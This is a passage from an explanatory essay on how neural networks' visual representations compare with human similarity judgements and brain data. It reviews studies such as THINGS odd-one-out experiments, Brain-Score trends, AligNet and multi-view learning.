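A study of language models from the same year seems to suggest the opposite. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) also examined judgements about the 1,854 THINGS objects. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the study compared choices by people, ChatGPT-3.5 (which works with text) and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 (a multimodal model that also accepts images), and derived 66 dimensions for each.

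The models' dimensions were easy to interpret and included "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". They aligned strongly with the human dimensions and with activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places. Xinhua (2025) reports that multimodal models matched people's choices better than the other models did.

People judge similarity by appearance as well as meaning. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition via Behavior-Derived Semantic* (2026) lists 66 dimensions underlying human similarity judgements. Several are visual, such as "white", "tubular" and "long or thin", and others combine appearance and meaning, such as "wood-related or brown" and "decay-related or grainy". A wooden table leg would probably have high weights for "wood-related or brown" and "long or thin", and a cat's leg for "animal-related" and "body part-related".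 An everyday category such as legs therefore needn't correspond to a single dimension in models of people's judgements. Similarly, a network dimension that mixes appearance and meaning isn't necessarily a sign that the network's vision is unlike ours.

The way Du and colleagues collected choices could help explain why their models seem so much more human-like than VGG-16. Mahner and colleagues calculated VGG-16's choices from its activations, but a language model can be given a question in words and write an answer. It can draw on what people have written about objects, including which ones they class together. The method for finding dimensions is less likely to explain the difference, because Du and colleagues used SPoSE, an older method related to VICE that also looks for a small number of dimensions with no negative weights.

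The wording of the question might also affect the result. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) cites earlier research in which language models arranged concepts differently depending on the task, while people's arrangements stayed consistent across cultures. One set of written answers may therefore show only one of several arrangements a model can produce.

Text models also receive different input from vision networks. A vision network may group lizards with plants because of a green background or leaf-like texture, and the word "lizard" contains neither cue. But this can't be the whole explanation, because multimodal models can use images and were more consistent with people.

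Training on text seems to help, although it doesn't guarantee human-like judgements. Mahner and colleagues found that the image-and-text network CLIP had a smaller visual bias than other networks but still had one. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested two newer multimodal models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the Levels triplets. Both roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision networks, but did clearly worse than vision networks retrained on human-like judgements.

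Easily interpreted dimensions in a language model don't show that its categories have the same members as people's, because VGG-16's animal dimension was easy to interpret too. The strong correlation with human dimensions is better evidence of a match, but even with a high correlation, a model can place some objects differently than people do.

The difference seems most likely to come from a combination of training on language and answering in words, but comparing VGG-16 with Gemini can't separate the two effects. One way to separate them would be to calculate choices from a multimodal model's internal representations of the photographs, then compare the resulting dimensions with those from its written answers. If the dimensions from its representations were mainly visual and those from its answers mainly semantic, being asked to answer in words would explain much of the difference.

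### Similarity changes with context

People don't use one fixed scale of similarity. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which people might pair as foods if the third object is a table. If the third object is wine, they might pair the milk with the wine instead. A model with fixed weights can produce both choices, because wine is a better match for milk than a tomato is.

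Context sometimes changes which properties matter, as with Goodman's travellers and their suitcases. In 1986 the psychologist Robert Nosofsky showed that distances in a space could predict human judgements very well if the weight of each dimension changed with the context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to neural networks.

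Their data came from an experiment in which people saw one image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues combined the two chosen images with one of the six that the person hadn't chosen, which gave six triplets for each screen. The central image became the context. The similarity of images i and j in context c is then

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the two representations after an adjustment that is the same in every context. A small added network calculates the matrix A_c from the context image. In the simplest case, A_c multiplies each property by a weight in the dot product.

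One of the triplets has a dog, a canoe, and a horse and cart. In a hypothetical layer with an animal unit and a vehicle unit, the dog could be (1, 0), the canoe (0, 1) and the horse and cart (0.6, 0.8). With a deer as the context, the weight of the animal unit might double and that of the vehicle unit might halve.

| Pair | No context | Deer as context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dog and horse-cart | 0.6 | 1.2 |
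| Canoe and horse-cart | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Dog and canoe | 0 | 0 |

Without context, the model rejected the dog as the odd one out because the other two images show vehicles. With the deer as context, the context-sensitive model made the same choice as humans and rejected the canoe, because the other two images contain animals.

Born and colleagues tested three vision networks and a version of each that Muttenthaler and colleagues had retrained on human-like judgements. The table shows how often each of the six predicted the human choice.

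| Network | Original dot products | Fixed adjustment | Adjustment plus context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| DINOv2, retrained | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP, retrained | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT, retrained | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Adding context improved accuracy by about 7 to 10 percentage points over a fixed adjustment. The networks' original representations didn't change, so they must already have contained useful information that a fixed comparison didn't use. Some of the apparent mismatch between people and networks therefore comes from the rule for comparing representations. Even with context, the original ViT reached only 54% accuracy, which suggests that context can't fully make up for a poorly organised representation.

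The added parts learned from about a million human trials, so the gain shows what researchers can extract from a representation with human guidance. A network wouldn't necessarily make these weight changes on its own. Born and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in how they built the new triplets, which treat two images as a pair because someone matched both to the same central image. If the central image shows a deer in a forest, someone might choose one image for its similar animal and another for its similar forest, and those two images needn't resemble each other.

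Context matters less for Mahner and colleagues' overall result because they estimated the similarity of two objects by averaging over many different third objects, which reduces the effect of any one context. Their human dimensions also explained most of the explainable variation with fixed weights. But an average can't show how a person would group an object in a particular situation. Muttenthaler and colleagues say that their own models ignore context too.

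### Judging by looks or by knowledge

The odd-one-out task may measure what people know about objects rather than how they see them. A dog and a goldfish look different, but someone who knows that both are animals may pair them and choose a boot as the odd one out. If people rely on such knowledge, a network could represent visual appearance much as they do and still make different choices.

Some evidence supports this objection. Every object in THINGS has a familiar name, so people can easily draw on what they know about it. A text model also produced human-like dimensions, although it couldn't see the photographs. In another study, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), representations from language models predicted people's choices about THINGS photographs, but their accuracy stayed below the ceiling of about 68%, and they diverged from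 people on visual dimensions. The human judgements therefore seem to depend partly on knowledge that a model can learn from text and partly on appearance.

Networks can also agree well with people about images that involve little knowledge of diet, habitat or use, such as geometric shapes. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found good alignment in networks with various designs, sizes and kinds of training. Convolutional networks matched people best in their final layer, while transformers trained on images with text did so in their middle layers. Comparing only the last layers could therefore make those transformers seem less human-like than they are.

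Mahner and colleagues accept that people may recognise objects by a mainly visual strategy, and call this an open question. They argue that VGG-16 would still be a poor model of human mental representations as measured by similarity judgements. This is a fair defence of their result, but it doesn't show that people and the network see the photographs differently. The larger share of semantic dimensions in people could come from knowledge they add after recognising the objects.

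The objection is less convincing for some of the other evidence. The infant scans by O'Doherty and colleagues suggest that people don't need to learn facts about animals to start grouping them. The starfish triplet doesn't require much knowledge either, since a fox and a cat both have fur, pointed ears and four legs, while a starfish has none of these. A lack of knowledge about animals also doesn't fully explain why VGG-16's animal dimension includes cages, because a person judging whole objects by their looks would have little reason to group a cage with a cow.

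A better test would use unfamiliar objects, like the "dax" in the experiment with children, and show them to people and networks from the same angles. People would have no names or uses to rely on, so any remaining disagreement between them and the networks would more likely come from how each processes appearance.

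## Whether newer training brings networks closer to human categories

Many of the networks described so far learned from still photographs with one label each. Newer networks learn from much larger collections, from text as well as images, or from several views of one scene. Some researchers expect networks to become more like each other and more like people as they improve, whatever their training. If so, mismatches such as grey spirals should shrink without any special effort.

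### Three hypotheses about convergence

Olah and colleagues proposed "universality", the idea that the same features form in different networks. Their best examples were curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which they found in four convolutional networks of different designs. They thought the idea was probably true, but said these simple features might be unusual in forming across different networks.

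*Universal dimensions of visual representation* examines more than 200,000 dimensions, or directions along which activations vary, in networks with different designs and training tasks. Some dimensions recurred across networks. These appeared at every depth and included both simple image statistics and aspects of the image's meaning.

Networks can be similar to one another without sharing human categories, though. High-low frequency detectors recur across networks, but people have no everyday category for what they detect. Networks trained on the same pictures and labels also learn the same mistakes. For example, several scene classifiers classified a swimming hole with blue water as a grotto. If grey spirals help separate ImageNet's classes, many ImageNet networks might learn to detect them. The metamers of Feather and colleagues are also evidence against a strong version of universality.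 Images that produced the same response in one network as a photograph were usually unrecognisable to other networks, so networks that share many features can still differ in which differences between images they ignore.

The natural abstraction hypothesis makes a broader claim, about learners in general. The researcher John Wentworth, who named it, divides it into three parts:

- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters for predicting things far away.
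- **Human compatibility:** these summaries are the categories that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** a wide variety of learners arrive at roughly the same summaries.

A wheel contains a vast number of atoms, but someone predicting where a car will go can summarize them with just the wheel's size, direction and speed. Networks could agree with each other on a summary that people don't use, in which case the hypothesis would be right about convergence but wrong about human compatibility.

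*Reverse Predictivity* provides evidence that neither kind of agreement is complete. Researchers usually test whether a network resembles a brain by using the network's activations to predict the responses of neurons. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar also did the reverse, using neurons to predict the network's units. Suppose a network has units for legs, fur and grey spirals, and an area of the brain has neurons for legs and fur only. The network gets a perfect score on the usual test because its units predict every neuron. The reverse test reveals the mismatch because the neurons can't predict the unit for grey spirals.

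According to Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026), the main data came from 288 recording sites in two macaques and 1,320 images of ten kinds of object. The sites were in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a region that helps to recognise objects. Networks that explained about half the variation in the neurons' responses often contained units whose activity could not be predicted from those responses. By contrast, each monkey's neurons predicted the other's about equally well. The units that the neurons could predict also better predicted how people and monkeys performed on visual tasks.

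So networks seem to share some features with primates and to have others of their own. Making a network larger improved its predictions of the neurons but made its units harder to predict from them, which is hard to reconcile with steady convergence. Still, another visual area, such as V4, might respond to the same property as a unit that IT can't predict. The ten kinds of object, which included elephants, cars and chairs, also probably gave little chance to test a unit that responds to grey spirals.

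*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that networks trained on different tasks, data and even media are converging on one statistical model of reality. Pictures and sentences are different records of the same world, so a system that predicts either well might need to represent the same underlying things. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla found some evidence for this by comparing networks trained only on images with networks trained only on text. Their representations partly matched, most closely in the middle and later layers. The match persisted when the researchers changed a picture's appearance but collapsed when they removed objects from the picture or scrambled the word order.

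This shared part is unlikely to include grey spirals, since captions rarely mention them. Because the match is only partial, the vision network could have many features of its own.

The 2024 paper extends the Platonic hypothesis to brains, arguing that brains and networks are becoming more alike because they face similar tasks and data. It also reports that networks' measures of image similarity often match people's judgments, even when the networks' training had nothing to do with human perception. *MAME* found a close match between networks and people on higher-level features but differences in early visual processing. One possible reason is that the first filters of ResNet-50 each cover only 7 by 7 pixels, so they miss gradual changes across a larger area.

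### More accurate networks, less like primates

If the Platonic hypothesis is right about brains, networks should become more like brains as they improve. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this was true for years but no longer is. They compared networks' accuracy on ImageNet with their similarity to primates in three datasets.

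One comparison used Brain-Score, which publicly ranks networks by how well they match data from brains and behaviour. To score a network against IT neurons, researchers fit a weighted sum of its units to the neurons' responses to some images, then test the predictions on other images. The best scores rose with ImageNet accuracy until networks reached about 70% accuracy and explained roughly half the variation in the neurons' responses. Above that accuracy, more accurate networks tended to predict the responses less well.

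In another comparison, Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of networks against recordings from monkeys that fixated on different parts of each picture. The networks came from one software library, which made it easier to compare designs. About 30% of them matched human accuracy on ImageNet, and four exceeded it. As accuracy increased, similarity to the neurons again rose and then fell. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that exceeded human accuracy, resembled IT no more closely than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

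The remaining dataset came from ClickMe, an online game in which players highlighted the parts of a picture that were most useful for recognising the object. The researchers mapped which pixels most affected each network's answer and correlated these maps with the players' maps. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 came closest to people, accounting for about half the variation in their maps. More accurate networks matched people less well, and some relied on backgrounds and watermarks.

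The researchers examined whether the networks' design or training explained the decline. Among the less accurate networks, those with larger training sets tended to resemble neurons more closely. Among the more accurate ones, none of the factors they examined explained the differences, including size, training data and whether the network was convolutional or a transformer.

The reversal appears in three separate datasets, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one experiment. However, the trends describe only the networks that came closest to primates at each level of accuracy. Linsley and colleagues also acknowledge that, by some measures, networks have continued to become more human-like. In earlier research, more accurate networks agreed better with people's object labels and had more human-like patterns of errors.

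Some of the decline may come from what brain recordings measure. *Scene segmentation processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment* found a similar decline with electrical signals recorded from the scalp. Networks that were better at naming objects were worse at predicting signals from about a tenth of a second after a picture appeared, and their early layers predicted these signals better than their late layers did. The paper suggests that the signals mainly reflect how the brain separates a scene into parts before it recognises objects. A network that specialises in categories could therefore do worse on such a test. That explanation seems less likely for IT, which has a role in recognition, and it can't explain the decline in the ClickMe comparison, which used people's own choices.

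### A match in texture

A network can also match a brain region because both are insensitive to differences that people notice. Jagadeesh and Gardner, in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, compared pictures of objects with synthetic images that contained similar features in scrambled arrangements. People easily tell the two apart. But activity in the parts of the visual cortex that respond to particular categories distinguished one category from another, not an object from its scrambled version. Networks trained on ImageNet were similarly insensitive to the arrangement.

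*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) starts from the fact that better object recognition doesn't reliably make a network better at predicting brain responses. Its general explanation is that networks and the human visual system match because both have texture-like representations, not because of global form. This fits the New York University experiments, in which networks did consistently worse than people when only a silhouette could identify the object.

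If this explanation is right, a network could become more like a person while becoming less like these brain regions. EVA-02 and MobileNetV3 may be an example, since they matched IT equally well. In other tests, EVA-CLIP, from the same family as EVA-02, was among the best at using the arrangement of parts, while MobileNetV3 lost most of its accuracy when researchers shuffled small image tiles. A brain score would then be weak evidence of whether a network has a human category such as legs, which depends on how parts fit together.

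In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the networks with the best brain scores also have the most human-like representations of texture. They used 12 convolutional networks and 5,640 pictures of textures, which people had sorted into 47 classes such as "striped", "scaly" and "blotchy".

For each network, the researchers calculated how strongly every pair of units responded at the same places in the picture:

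G(i, j) = Fᵢ₁Fⱼ₁ + Fᵢ₂Fⱼ₂ + … + FᵢₘFⱼₘ

Here Fᵢ₁ is the activation of unit i at position 1, and m is the number of positions. Suppose a unit for grey has activations of 1, 1, 0 and 0 at four positions. If a unit for spirals has the same activations, G is 2. If the spirals are at the other two positions, G is 0. The measure therefore records that a picture contains grey spirals, but not where they are. Researchers have long used these sums to describe textures, and the style transfer that gave the cat an elephant's skin builds on the same idea.

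The researchers had a computer group the pictures into 47 clusters by these measurements, then calculated how much information the clusters carried about the human classes. A perfect match would carry about 5.5 bits. The best network reached about 2.7 bits, about as much as a perfect sort into six or seven equal groups would carry. Texture scores did not correlate significantly with any of seven Brain-Score measures, and all seven correlations were slightly negative.

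With only 12 networks, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a weak relationship. All 12 were older convolutional networks trained on ImageNet labels, and transformers might match human categories better. The result does show that networks known for relying on texture don't necessarily group textures as people do, and their texture features may be unfamiliar to people.

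### Changing where a network finds its evidence

If better networks don't become human-like automatically, researchers can train them to be. Linsley and colleagues did this with Harmonization, which adds a penalty during ordinary ImageNet training when the pixels that affect the network's answer differ from the areas that ClickMe players highlighted. This made the networks better at predicting the responses of IT neurons and made their sensitivity to adversarial changes more human-like. However, the method requires people to mark a large number of pictures by hand.

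Harmonization directly changes which evidence a network uses. A network that recognised wolves by the snow would have to use the animal instead. But the highlighted areas show only where the evidence is, not what the network detects there. If players highlight a ram's horn, a network that detects grey spirals already uses the right pixels, so the penalty probably wouldn't change that feature. It wouldn't change the feature for snails either, since people might highlight the shell.

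### AligNet and human judgements of similarity

AligNet changes how a network arranges pictures. The obvious approach would be to retrain a network on the millions of human odd-one-out choices in THINGS. Lampinen and Greff explain that these choices cover only a few thousand images, so a large network would fit those images too closely and forget much of what it had learned. The AligNet researchers therefore used three steps:

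1. They took SigLIP-SO400M, a large network trained on images and text, and kept its weights fixed. They trained only a small adapter on top of it to predict the human choices. The result is the "teacher".
2. They used the teacher to group ImageNet pictures into clusters, drew triplets with the help of those clusters, and recorded the teacher's probability for each choice. This produced millions of artificial judgements about a million pictures.
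3. They retrained other networks, the "students", to give the same probabilities.

The students' loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's, the loss for a triplet is the sum over the three pairs of

p × log₂(p / q)

The example of the ram, the snail and the ewe shows what this loss can and can't change. Suppose the teacher assigns an 80% probability to pairing the two sheep. The student in the table is the toy layer from earlier, and its probabilities are calculated with the same formula as in the analysis of human choices.

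| Pair | Teacher | Student before | Student with fleece activations doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ram and snail | 15% | 44% | 14% |
| Ram and ewe | 80% | 37% | 80% |
| Snail and ewe | 5% | 19% | 6% |
| Loss in bits | | 0.56 | 0.002 |

Doubling the fleece activations removes almost all the loss and leaves the grey-spiral unit unchanged. Deleting that unit would also make the student pair the two sheep, but the loss doesn't require this. The toy student's output now matches people's judgment of the three animals, but the student still has a feature that people don't use.

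The teacher agreed with people on 61.7% of THINGS triplets, close to the ceiling of about 67%. The real students improved a great deal. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that every student scored between 65.7% and 68.6% on triplets of three broadly different categories, whereas the weakest had scored 36.1% before retraining. People agreed with one another on only 61.9% of these triplets, but that figure is not directly comparable with the students' scores, because the researchers scored the students against the majority's choice, which is easier to predict than one person's.

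The students' uncertainty also became more human-like. On the same kind of triplet, its correlation with people's response times rose from near zero to about 0.5.

Retraining also helped with tasks that didn't involve judging similarity. When the networks were given one labelled example of each class, retraining improved their classification of new pictures in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. DINOv2 did 2.7 times as well on a dataset of pets. Rearranging the networks' representations could produce this kind of gain. If a network represents lizards as close to plants, one picture of a lizard is a poor example of "animal". After retraining, lizards were closer to other animals, so the same picture was a more useful example.

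All the student networks also improved on four tests in which the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures. For instance, a network that learned "dog" from some breeds might be tested on other breeds. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks often misclassify, rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

These gains suggest that some features may have changed too, because the researchers retrained the students' weights and not just an adapter. But the published measurements are mostly of distances and accuracy. To find out whether a grey-spiral feature survives, someone would have to learn sparse dictionaries for the same student before and after retraining and compare their directions.

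AligNet's main drawback is that it depends on human judgements. According to Mehta and Bonner, the choices in THINGS came from about 12,000 people. Once researchers have the teacher, they can use it to retrain many students without collecting more judgements. But the students also inherit the limits of the data, including any choices people based on what they know about the objects rather than how the objects look.

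### A few broad classes

Mehta and Bonner trained networks from scratch on photographs sorted into broad classes, without human similarity judgements. They varied the number of classes from 2 to 64. With eight classes, a label carries at most 3 bits of information, compared with almost 10 bits for one of ImageNet's thousand. Each of the eight classes contained well over 100,000 varied pictures.

The researchers ranked every pair of objects by how dissimilar they were in a network's representations and in people's judgements, then correlated the two rankings. Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched people's judgements better than any other network tested, including CLIP and DINOv3, which learned from far more data. They also matched higher visual areas of human and macaque brains as well as or better than networks trained on a thousand classes.

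Discarding detail from an ordinary network didn't have the same effect as training on broad classes. When the researchers reduced a network trained on a thousand classes to its few main directions, its similarity to the brain followed a different pattern. Training on the new labels had changed how the network represented pictures, as we might expect when every weight is learned under a different loss. Results were similar when the researchers reweighted each network's units before comparing it with the brain, so differences in scale alone are unlikely to explain the match.

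A grey-spiral feature would be at more risk here than under AligNet. In the earlier example with the ram and the coil of wire, grey spirals became useless once the labels only separated living things from the rest. Similarly, if the broad classes here separate animals from objects, training would put little pressure on the network to strengthen a detector that responds to both rams and wire. The detector might still form as a by-product or as part of a more useful feature.

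One drawback of the broad classes is that they come from an already trained network. When that network is CLIP, much of the human organisation that the new network learns may come from CLIP's training on text. But similar trends appeared with labels from an ordinary AlexNet, with hand-made distinctions and with broad WordNet categories, so CLIP can't be the whole explanation. The networks may also be worse at tasks that need fine distinctions. Training a network to tell only eight classes apart doesn't directly teach it to separate a toy poodle from a miniature one, though people seldom need to do that either.

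### Learning new tasks quickly

People have to regroup things as their needs change, as Goodman's travellers do with their suitcases. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, suggest that this need to regroup things shapes how people represent what they see. Meta-learning means training a system on many different tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones.

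The researchers used a sparse dictionary of a late layer in CLIP to make thousands of tasks. Each task came from one direction in the dictionary, such as one for fabric items or small animals, and a picture counted as positive if it activated that direction. A transformer saw a sequence of pictures and had to guess whether each was positive. It was given no description of the task, so it had to work out the rule from feedback on earlier trials.

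The transformer didn't receive raw pictures. Four existing networks, whose weights stayed fixed, turned the pictures into activations, and training learned a matrix P that converted each list of activations x into a new list Px. The researchers tested this new list by itself, without the transformer. In its simplest form, the similarity of two pictures x and y is then

(Px)ᵀ(Py) = xᵀ(PᵀP)y

The matrix PᵀP can strengthen, weaken or combine properties, but because the same matrix is applied to every picture, it can only bring out properties already present in the fixed network. This form of meta-learning changes the distances between pictures without changing the original features.

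That was enough to improve the match with people's THINGS choices for all four networks. It also helped predict how people learned hidden rules, such as whether an object belongs in a kitchen. When people instead had to learn which of two objects earned a larger reward, it helped for only two of the four networks.

Demircan and colleagues repeated the training with tasks based on directions from an earlier layer of CLIP, which represented textures, repeating patterns and parts of objects. These tasks were less effective in nearly all the behavioural tests. A network trained on the original high-level tasks without having to infer them from examples also usually did worse, so exposure to human-like concepts explains only part of the gain.

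The method needs no human similarity judgements, but its tasks come from CLIP, which was trained on pictures that people had described in words. If the dictionary contained a direction for grey spirals, the method would turn it into a task like any other, and P would have to preserve the feature. Without one, P might weaken the feature, though the underlying network would still compute it.

The matrix P could be more useful for legs. If a network has split the category into separate features for cat legs and table legs, P can add the two to produce a single number that is high for either kind. This requires a task that rewards treating the two alike, but no new detector.

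### Several views of the same scene

None of these methods shows a network what an object looks like from another side. People get that information constantly by moving around and handling things. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested networks that learn to predict, from several photographs of one place, where each camera was and how far away each point in the picture is.

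The test also removes some of the knowledge that may influence judgements about familiar objects. People saw three images, two of the same object from different viewpoints and one of another object, and had to pick the odd one out. Some objects were chairs and tables, but others were abstract shapes with no name or use. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials.

The best network, VGGT, was not trained on this task. It estimates the depth of every pixel and the certainty of each estimate. When two images show the same object, points in one correspond to points in the other, so VGGT's certainty should be higher. The researchers gave it the images in pairs and picked the image whose pairs produced the lowest certainty as the one showing a different object.

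| | Accuracy (0 is chance, 100 is a perfect score) |
| --- | --- |
| VGGT | 83.0 |
| People | 78.9 |
| DINOv2, comparing single images | 28.5 |

The difference between VGGT and people wasn't statistically significant. Trials that were difficult for VGGT also tended to be difficult for people, who were right 63.0% of the time on the trials where the model's certainty separated the images least and 92.5% of the time where it separated them most.

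DINOv2 scored low even though it was among the best networks on the anagram test. It can evidently use the arrangement of parts in one picture without being able to recognise the same object from a new angle. But DINOv2 is also VGGT's first stage, with its weights fixed, so its activations must contain much of the information that VGGT uses. VGGT's later layers learned to combine that information across images. This training therefore adds new features and leaves DINOv2's features, including any for grey spirals, in place.

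The later layers might even use a grey spiral, such as a ram's horn, to match two views of the same ram, because the tip of the horn is easy to find again from another angle. Matching the horn with a snail's shell would be a mistake, since they are different surfaces. Training on several views therefore doesn't reward a network for treating all grey spirals as one kind of thing.

The training also gives the network no reason to group all legs together, because it rewards matching a table's leg with the same leg seen from another viewpoint, and a cat's leg is a different object even though it has a similar position under the body. VGGT also needs photographs with depth and camera positions, which are harder to collect than ordinary pictures, although people get comparable information from having two eyes and moving around. Its results suggest that a network can learn the shape of unfamiliar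 things about as well as people do and still lack the categories people sort them into.
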